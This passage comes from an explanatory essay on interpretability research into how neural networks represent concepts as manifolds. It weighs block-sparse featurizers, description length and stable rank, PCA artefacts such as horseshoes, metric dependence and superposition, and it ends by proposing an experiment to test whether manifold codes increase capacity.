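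Concepts also seem to be spread over several blocks in real models. When Jerpelea and Ananthram trained BSFs on DINOv3 and CLIP, another image model, they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see the effect of removing a concept. Chang and Krutsylo measured how DINOv3's activations differ between an object in a photograph and its background. The best single block of an ordinary BSF rebuilt about a fifth of this difference, and four blocks rebuilt 45%.

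Training with outlines of the objects doubled the share in one block to 43%, but reduced the share of total variance that the BSF explained from 80% to 77%. The low share in one block for ordinary BSFs isn't necessarily a failure, since a network may represent a dog as a combination of concepts such as fur, ears and legs.

### What a shorter description means

The true manifolds in real activations are unknown, so *Structuring Sparsity* compares featurizers by the length of the message needed to send an activation to someone who already has the dictionary. The message specifies the active blocks, their coordinates and a correction for the remaining error. A small share of the length of the dictionary's own description is added to each message's length.

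Identifying which k of G blocks are active takes log₂ of the number of possible choices. For 16 of 10,000 blocks, this is about 168 bits. If each block has three dimensions, an SAE with the same number of directions has 30,000 atoms, 48 of them active, and identifying those takes about 511 bits. The blocks need fewer bits because each label covers three directions.

Sending coordinates and corrections also takes bits. A number with variance σ² takes about ½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ) bits to send if the permitted error is δ, so a coordinate whose variance is 15 times the permitted error takes about 2 bits. Larger blocks have more coordinates to send but leave less error to correct, so the best block size depends on which effect is stronger.

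To choose a reasonable error, the researchers rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely. Image classification barely got worse until the rounding removed about 20% of the variance, but depth estimation needed an error of at most about 10%. At the 20% level, the Grassmannian BSF gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. The vanilla BSF did best with blocks of one to three dimensions, and with one-dimensional blocks it is an ordinary SAE. The researchers warn that these minima are shallow and that the general trend is more reliable than any exact size.

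The published comparison keeps the numbers of blocks and active blocks fixed as block size grows, so it doesn't directly measure the saving from 511 to 168 bits. For instance, it compares an SAE with 16 of 10,000 atoms active to a BSF with 16 of 10,000 blocks active, and both need 168 bits for the labels. The BSF's description is shorter because its additional coordinates save more bits in corrections than they take to encode.

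The figure of 511 bits also assumes that every set of 48 atoms is equally likely. If the atoms were always active in the same groups of three, a code with one label per group would again need only 168 bits. A saving in labels therefore reflects the network's tendency to use certain directions together, which a list of single directions doesn't show.

However, description length doesn't measure the network's capacity. The activations are the same whether a researcher describes them with atoms or with blocks, so a shorter description doesn't mean the network holds more concepts. Later layers read concepts from these activations, not from a list of labels, so what they can use depends on how accurately they can read each concept despite interference. Description length doesn't measure that accuracy.

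The size of the dictionary doesn't measure how many concepts the network has either. The researchers tried up to 32,768 blocks, and reconstruction improved with every increase, so they saw no sign of a natural number of blocks.

### How many dimensions does a concept need?

A BSF may not use all the dimensions of its blocks. To measure how many it uses, *Structuring Sparsity* reports the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For the values inside a block, this is the total variance divided by the variance along the direction where it is greatest. A block that varies along only one direction has a stable rank of 1, and one that varies equally along three has a stable rank of 3.

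In DINOv3, the average stable rank levelled off near three, even when blocks had 16 dimensions. The paper concludes that DINOv3's concepts are about three-dimensional on average.

But stable rank gives little weight to the weaker directions. In the curve block from InceptionV1, for example, the first three harmonics account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. If the two coordinates of each harmonic share its variance equally, the strongest direction has 29.5% and the stable rank is 3.4. That matches neither the six dimensions needed to capture 89% of the variance nor the concept's intrinsic dimension of one.

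The paper's appendix also reports the effective rank, which is based on the entropy of the variances and is more sensitive to weak directions. With 16-dimensional blocks, it is about 10 for the vanilla and Grassmannian BSFs and below 3 for the Group Lasso BSF, so the estimated dimension depends on both the measure and the method. Chang and Krutsylo plotted one 12-dimensional block from a vanilla BSF trained on DINOv3. Its first three principal components held only 35% of the variance, so it doesn't fit into three dimensions, though they didn't choose this block as typical.

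The estimate also assumes that each block holds one concept. A block that merged three one-dimensional features would have a stable rank of up to three without containing any three-dimensional concept. A concept split between two blocks would seem to need fewer dimensions than it does.

### Blocks for language models

*Structuring Sparsity* tests BSFs only on models that process or generate images, and suggests that blocks would probably be a poor match for language. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) applies a similar idea to the language models GPT-2 and Mistral-7B.

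They first proved that single directions are inefficient. Suppose a feature varies in all directions within part of a D-dimensional subspace, and an SAE may activate at most k atoms at once to represent it, with k smaller than D. The total number of atoms the SAE needs then grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((D−k)/k), where ε is the permitted error. For a three-dimensional feature and one active atom, halving the error takes at least about four times as many atoms. If three atoms can be active at once, three atoms in total are enough for any accuracy.

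Allowing enough active atoms doesn't solve the problem if training penalizes the sum of the SAE's activations. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that, under this penalty, adding another atom can lower the loss even when the existing atoms span the feature. This result extends what Michaud and colleagues saw on their toy circle.

Their own method, SASA, also selects whole groups of directions. A further penalty shrinks directions that a group hardly needs, so groups can end up with different numbers of dimensions. On GPT-2, SASA reduced absorption, a common fault of SAEs in which an atom for a general concept, such as months, fails to activate for one of its members because a more specific atom activates instead. But SASA rebuilt the activations less accurately than an SAE of the same size.

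In layer 8 of Mistral-7B, the researchers compared the parts of the SAE and SASA dictionaries that respond to the names of months. Of the 77 SAE atoms that responded, the top twelve supplied 28% of the activity. Of the eight SASA groups that responded, two supplied 67%, and the average positions of the twelve months in the strongest group formed a complete ring in calendar order. SASA therefore concentrated the months in fewer units, though the other six groups still supplied a third of the activity.

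## Where is the argument for manifold packing weak?

The argument that concept manifolds let a network hold more concepts has five steps:

1. Related values, such as the months, can share a small subspace.
2. Only a few manifolds are active on any one input.
3. The subspaces of the active manifolds overlap little.
4. A network that uses manifolds can therefore hold more concepts than one that doesn't.
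5. Trained networks use manifolds for that reason.

Most of the evidence concerns the claim that a concept's values can share a small subspace. This evidence is strong for curve orientation in InceptionV1 and for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The claim that only a few manifolds are active at once is much less certain, because researchers who train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) or block-sparse featurizers often decide in advance how many units can be active. Researchers have also rarely measured how much the active subspaces overlap. Gurnee and colleagues found nearly perpendicular subspaces for the characters left in a line and the length of the next word, but one pair of quantities is too little evidence to generalize to the thousands of concepts a layer may hold.

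Even if all three claims are true, they imply only that many manifolds can coexist in one layer. Whether a network can hold more concepts this way depends on how we count concepts and what we compare manifolds with.

### Are 30° and 31° two concepts?

The ring of curve orientations in InceptionV1 has 94% of its variance in eight dimensions. The number of concepts in those dimensions depends on the definition of a concept:

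| What counts as one concept | Concepts in eight dimensions | Concepts per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation as a whole | 1 | 0.125 |
| Each range of 36° | 10 | 1.25 |
| Each degree | 360 | 45 |
| Each tenth of a degree | 3,600 | 450 |

Engels and colleagues count a ring that doesn't split into simpler parts as one feature. By this definition, replacing twelve separate directions with a ring of months would reduce the number of features from twelve to one, although the network would still represent twelve months.

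One way to avoid this problem is to count only the values that the network can tell apart. Early in Claude 3.5 Haiku, that is about eight character counts out of 150, or little more than one for each of the curve's six dimensions. Specifying one of eight equally likely values takes 3 bits. Six independent on/off features on perpendicular directions carry 6 bits if each is active on half of inputs, but 1.7 bits if each is active on 5%. So the curve holds more information than six separate features only if those features are rarely active.

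Some concepts gain nothing from a manifold. The concept "this text is in French" needs only one direction, and a shared curve would not help a network store it with unrelated concepts that can occur in any combination.

Dog breeds are an intermediate case. They have no natural order, but a dog usually has only one breed. A network could therefore scatter 150 breeds over a sphere in six dimensions, with every pair at least 30 degrees apart, as calculated earlier for arbitrary labels. This uses no more dimensions than the curve for character counts, so the saving comes from the values excluding each other rather than from their order. Order helps in other ways, by keeping most errors small and letting the network shift easily from one value to another.

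The total saving also depends on how many of a layer's concepts have values that exclude each other. Suppose a layer uses 12,000 directions, and 10% of them each represent one value of a twelve-value concept like the month. Replacing each group of twelve directions with a circle in two dimensions would only reduce the total to 11,000. If half the directions represented such values, the total would fall to 7,000. Nobody knows the real share, and estimates of how many dimensions a typical concept needs depend on the featurizer.

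### Fewer dimensions can mean more errors

If directions can overlap, the number of dimensions a concept takes up matters less than the interference it can tolerate. Suppose a month and 32 other concepts are active, each at strength 1, and the other concepts lie in random subspaces. A decoder knows that a month is present and picks the nearest stored point. The table shows how large the layer must be for the decoder to be wrong only 0.3% of the time.

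| How the network stores the months | Dimensions for the months | Dimensions in the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Flat circle | 2 | about 4,200 |
| Curve with three harmonics | 6 | about 1,000 |
| Twelve perpendicular directions | 12 | about 770 |

The code with the fewest dimensions needs by far the largest layer because its values are closest together. In this example, the flat circle reduces the number of concepts that can be active at once, whereas under the packing argument it should increase that number.

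This calculation treats every wrong month as equally bad, but nearly all the errors on the circle are between neighbouring months. It also leaves out the weights and dimensions needed to use the code. Reading twelve directions takes six times as many weights as reading two, and some parts of a network are narrow. An attention head in Llama-3.1-8B has only 128 dimensions, which is enough for a six-dimensional curve of character counts but not for 150 perpendicular directions. These are good reasons to use manifolds, but they have more to do with how efficient and accurate the computation is than with how many concepts a layer can hold.

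### Loops and waves from smooth data

Much of the evidence for particular shapes comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses M. Shinn's paper on "phantom oscillations", which shows that PCA produces waves from signals that merely vary smoothly or are shifted in time.

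A random walk is a simple example. Suppose a thousand inputs come in a fixed order, and the activation takes a small random step in a high-dimensional space from each input to the next. Neighbouring inputs have similar activations because only a few steps separate them, but the steps follow no pattern. The first principal component is still close to half a cosine wave, falling once from the first input to the last. The second must be uncorrelated with the first, and the slowest wave that meets this condition is a full cosine wave, which falls and rises again.

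If x runs from 0 at the first input to 1 at the last, the two components are proportional to cos πx and cos 2πx. Since

cos 2πx = 2(cos πx)² − 1,

plotting one against the other gives a parabola. It starts at (1, 1), passes through (0, −1) and ends at (−1, 1), before scaling. The two components account for about 61% and 15% of the variance, so the plot looks like a good summary of the data.

Patterns that also appear in random data have misled interpretability researchers. *The purposeful drunkard*, a post by one of them, describes two components of a network's activations. One developed steadily with depth, while the other peaked in the middle layers and then fell back. The pattern seemed meaningful until the researcher found it in a random walk too.

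A closed loop is just as easy to produce. In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) made a list of 250 numbers by repeating each of 50 random numbers five times in a row, then made 1,000 copies of the list and shifted each by a random distance, wrapping numbers from one end around to the other. The leading principal components of these copies are a sine and a cosine, so plotting the copies along them gives a ring ordered by shift.

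Shifts can also make a signal seem to need more dimensions than it does. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives the example of neurons that all follow the same bell-shaped signal z(t), each with its own strength aᵢ. Their joint activity lies on a straight line. If the recordings come from different sessions, neuron i's response may be early or late by a small amount τᵢ, so its activity becomes

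aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t),

where z′ is the signal's rate of change. The second term adds another principal component, and larger shifts add more, which resemble higher harmonics.

The neurons in InceptionV1's ring have similar tuning curves with different centres, and the network uses these shifts to represent orientation. Timing errors can also produce shifted curves. The principal components look much the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell a population code from a timing error.

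### What a horseshoe does show

In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) explain when ordered data appear as a curve. They measured how often 401 members of the US House of Representatives disagreed with each other in 669 votes in 2005, then applied a formula that compresses large differences. Multidimensional scaling, a method closely related to PCA, placed the members on two horseshoes, roughly one for each party.

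The paper proves that members evenly spaced from left to right would form such a curve if the distances were accurate only between close neighbours. If all the distances were accurate, the same method would recover a straight line. Narrowly tuned features also preserve mainly local distances. For example, they can place a count of 42 close to 45, but 80 and 120 may look equally different from 42.

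The curve can still reflect gradual change in the data. *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data* found that data on gene activity in single cells form a horseshoe when the cells change gradually, but not when simulated cells fall into separate groups. Likewise, a circle of months is evidence that a model's activations change gradually with the month, but not that each component represents a separate variable or that the shape arose because it saves space.

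A horseshoe can also hide a variable. *Manifold learning* (2023) describes how some methods for finding curved surfaces fail on a long, thin strip. Their second coordinate is a harmonic of position along the strip instead of position across it, so a two-dimensional sheet looks like a curve. For an evenly filled strip, this happens if the length is more than twice the width.

### Controls

To find out whether a network uses a shape, researchers have to change the activations and check how the output changes. Engels and colleagues mention a U-shape that Hanna and colleagues found in GPT-2's representations of the numbers from 0 to 100, but that turned out to play no causal role. The curve for character counts passed this kind of test. However, the test doesn't show that the network uses the curve's shape, because moving a point to another place on the curve would also change the output if the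 network read only the subspace. A more specific test is to compare movement along the curve with movement in a straight line, as Goodfire did for the car in the valley.

A null baseline shows how much of a shape would appear without the structure that researchers think they have found. In the motor cortex, for example, neural activity seems to rotate through activation space during a reaching movement. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* reports that the rotation remained after the researchers shuffled the experimental conditions separately for each neuron, so it didn't depend on how the neurons' responses to particular conditions were related.

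Choosing a fair baseline can be difficult. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* describes a long dispute over which shuffles to use. One group found that the original shuffles couldn't distinguish important rotations from trivial ones. Later researchers objected that the existing shuffles destroyed the data instead of testing whether the rotations were trivial, and used a more complex shuffle to argue that the dynamics were real.

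For concept manifolds, a suitable baseline would be random activations that vary as smoothly with the concept as the real ones do. The test of InceptionV1's harmonics instead used the first harmonic plus random noise as its baseline. Such noise spreads its variance evenly over all the harmonics, while a smooth response has most of its variance in the lowest few. So the test ruled out noise as the source of the second and third harmonics, but smoothness could still explain them.

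Researchers also need to test shapes on examples they didn't use to fit them. A linear probe in a space of 4,096 dimensions can usually place the average activations for twelve months on a perfect circle in any order. Engels and colleagues limited this problem by reducing the activations to five principal components before fitting a circle. They also found a plane for the weekdays in Mistral 7B and projected phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" onto it. The early phrase lay closer to Sunday and the late one closer to Tuesday.

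That result suggests some continuity between the days, although Gupta and colleagues later measured only small shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. A held-out test can't show that the model uses the curve, since any smooth data would pass it.

### Distances and angles depend on the metric

A network's behaviour doesn't determine the distances between its activations. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) considers an activation h that the next layer multiplies by a matrix W. Replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹, for any invertible matrix D, leaves the output the same because WD⁻¹Dh = Wh, but it can change the distances and angles between activations.

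Cain tested this on a small image classifier. When D stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, the classifier's predictions didn't change, but about 37% of the images had a different nearest neighbour.

The same operation can turn separate directions into a circle. Suppose twelve months have perpendicular vectors of equal length. Subtracting their average leaves the variance spread evenly over eleven dimensions, so no circle stands out. But when projected onto one particular plane, the months lie around a circle in calendar order. Stretching that plane tenfold gives it 96% of the variance, so PCA shows a clear ring. The number of dimensions needed to account for 90% of the variance falls from ten to two.

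Several claims about packing don't depend on the metric. An invertible linear map preserves a manifold's intrinsic dimension and exact extrinsic dimension, whether two subspaces are independent, and whether the manifolds' extrinsic dimensions add up to more than d. It also preserves the resolution of a code if the noise goes through the same map, because the noise and the spacing between values stretch together. Claims about angles, or about how many dimensions hold most of the variance, do depend on the metric, so they need a reason for choosing a particular one.

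Normalisation in transformers provides part of that reason, because it depends on an activation's length, which a general stretch would change but a rotation wouldn't. Cain tested only small networks with a single transformation before the final classifier. He notes that normalisation may restrict the choice in larger ones.

### Does superposition explain where features lie?

In the original account of superposition, features overlap because there are more of them than dimensions. The account treats only the amount of overlap as important, not which features overlap. In 2024 Jake Mendel objected that this leaves out important structure. Engels and colleagues cite his objection as part of the discussion that clarified their view of linearity.

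Mendel imagines someone who knows what every feature in a layer means and when it is active. If that person builds a copy of the layer and gives the features random, nearly perpendicular directions, the same features will be active on the same inputs. However, Monday will no longer lie next to Tuesday, so later layers that depend on the order won't work. The positions of the features therefore contain information that the superposition hypothesis doesn't explain. Mendel thought researchers might need a separate explanation for each shape, an addition to the hypothesis, or a new theory.

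Engels and colleagues instead extend the hypothesis to sums of multi-dimensional features that lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. In this version, the order of the weekdays is the shape of a single feature rather than a relationship between seven. It is stricter than the original in one respect, because it requires features to be statistically independent on the inputs where they are all active.

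This answers the objection for the weekdays, but only because it allows a feature to have almost any shape, so it doesn't predict that the weekdays will form a ring. It is also hard to reconcile with relationships between concepts. In the autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues, for example, seasonal words lie near the months they occur with, so they are neither independent of the months nor perpendicular to them.

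Correlations between features can explain how the feature vectors are arranged if they are measured in the training text, independently of the network, as in the theory of Karkada and colleagues. A complete table of dot products between the network's own feature vectors would only restate their arrangement, because it determines that arrangement up to a rotation or reflection.

Mendel's objection weakens capacity estimates based on random subspaces, though it doesn't show that networks avoid superposition. If later layers rely on "Christmas" being close to "December", the network can't freely move the two apart to reduce interference.

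### Geometry without a shortage of space

Even if manifolds save space, the saving may be a side effect rather than the reason networks form them. Word statistics can produce a circle, and so can tasks such as modular addition, even in networks that have far more dimensions than they need.

Some of the best evidence that capacity matters comes from Prieto and colleagues' autoencoders, which arranged the months in a circle that disappeared as the layers became wider. But this is awkward evidence for packing, because in the version with artificial data the circle reduced accuracy while saving space.

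### The missing comparison

A direct test would compare networks that differ only in whether they use manifold codes, and measure how many concepts each can represent. Some of the experiments described earlier come close. Prieto and colleagues varied the width of their autoencoders but didn't control which code each network learned. Todd and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to have a better-shaped curve for character counts, but they measured how accurately it broke lines, not how many other concepts it could still represent.

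A suitable experiment could use artificial data with 1,000 concepts, each with twelve values in a cycle, and 32 concepts present at a time. All the networks would have the same width, number of weights, training data and training time. A penalty during training would make them store each concept in one of three ways:

- as a smooth closed curve in a small subspace
- as scattered points in a subspace of the same size
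- as twelve separate directions, which may overlap with those of other concepts

A fourth group of networks would have no such penalty. The researchers would increase the number of concepts until each network could no longer recover the values to a fixed accuracy on new combinations. Because every network would have to distinguish the same values, the result wouldn't depend on whether those values count as separate concepts.

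If the networks with curves held the most concepts, that would support the claim that manifolds increase capacity. If networks with scattered points held just as many, the gain would come from the small subspace rather than the curve. If networks with separate directions held the most, as the calculation for the months suggests, manifolds would reduce capacity under those conditions.

Comparing networks that have narrow layers with networks that have ample space would help to explain why manifolds form. If curves appeared only in narrow layers, a shortage of space would be a plausible cause, but if they appeared at every width, the data or the task would be a better explanation.

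The result could also depend on how the researchers scored errors. Counting all errors equally would favour codes that keep all the values far apart, while counting larger errors more heavily would favour curves, so they would need to report both scores. They would also need to check that the penalties on the codes hadn't simply made some networks harder to train.
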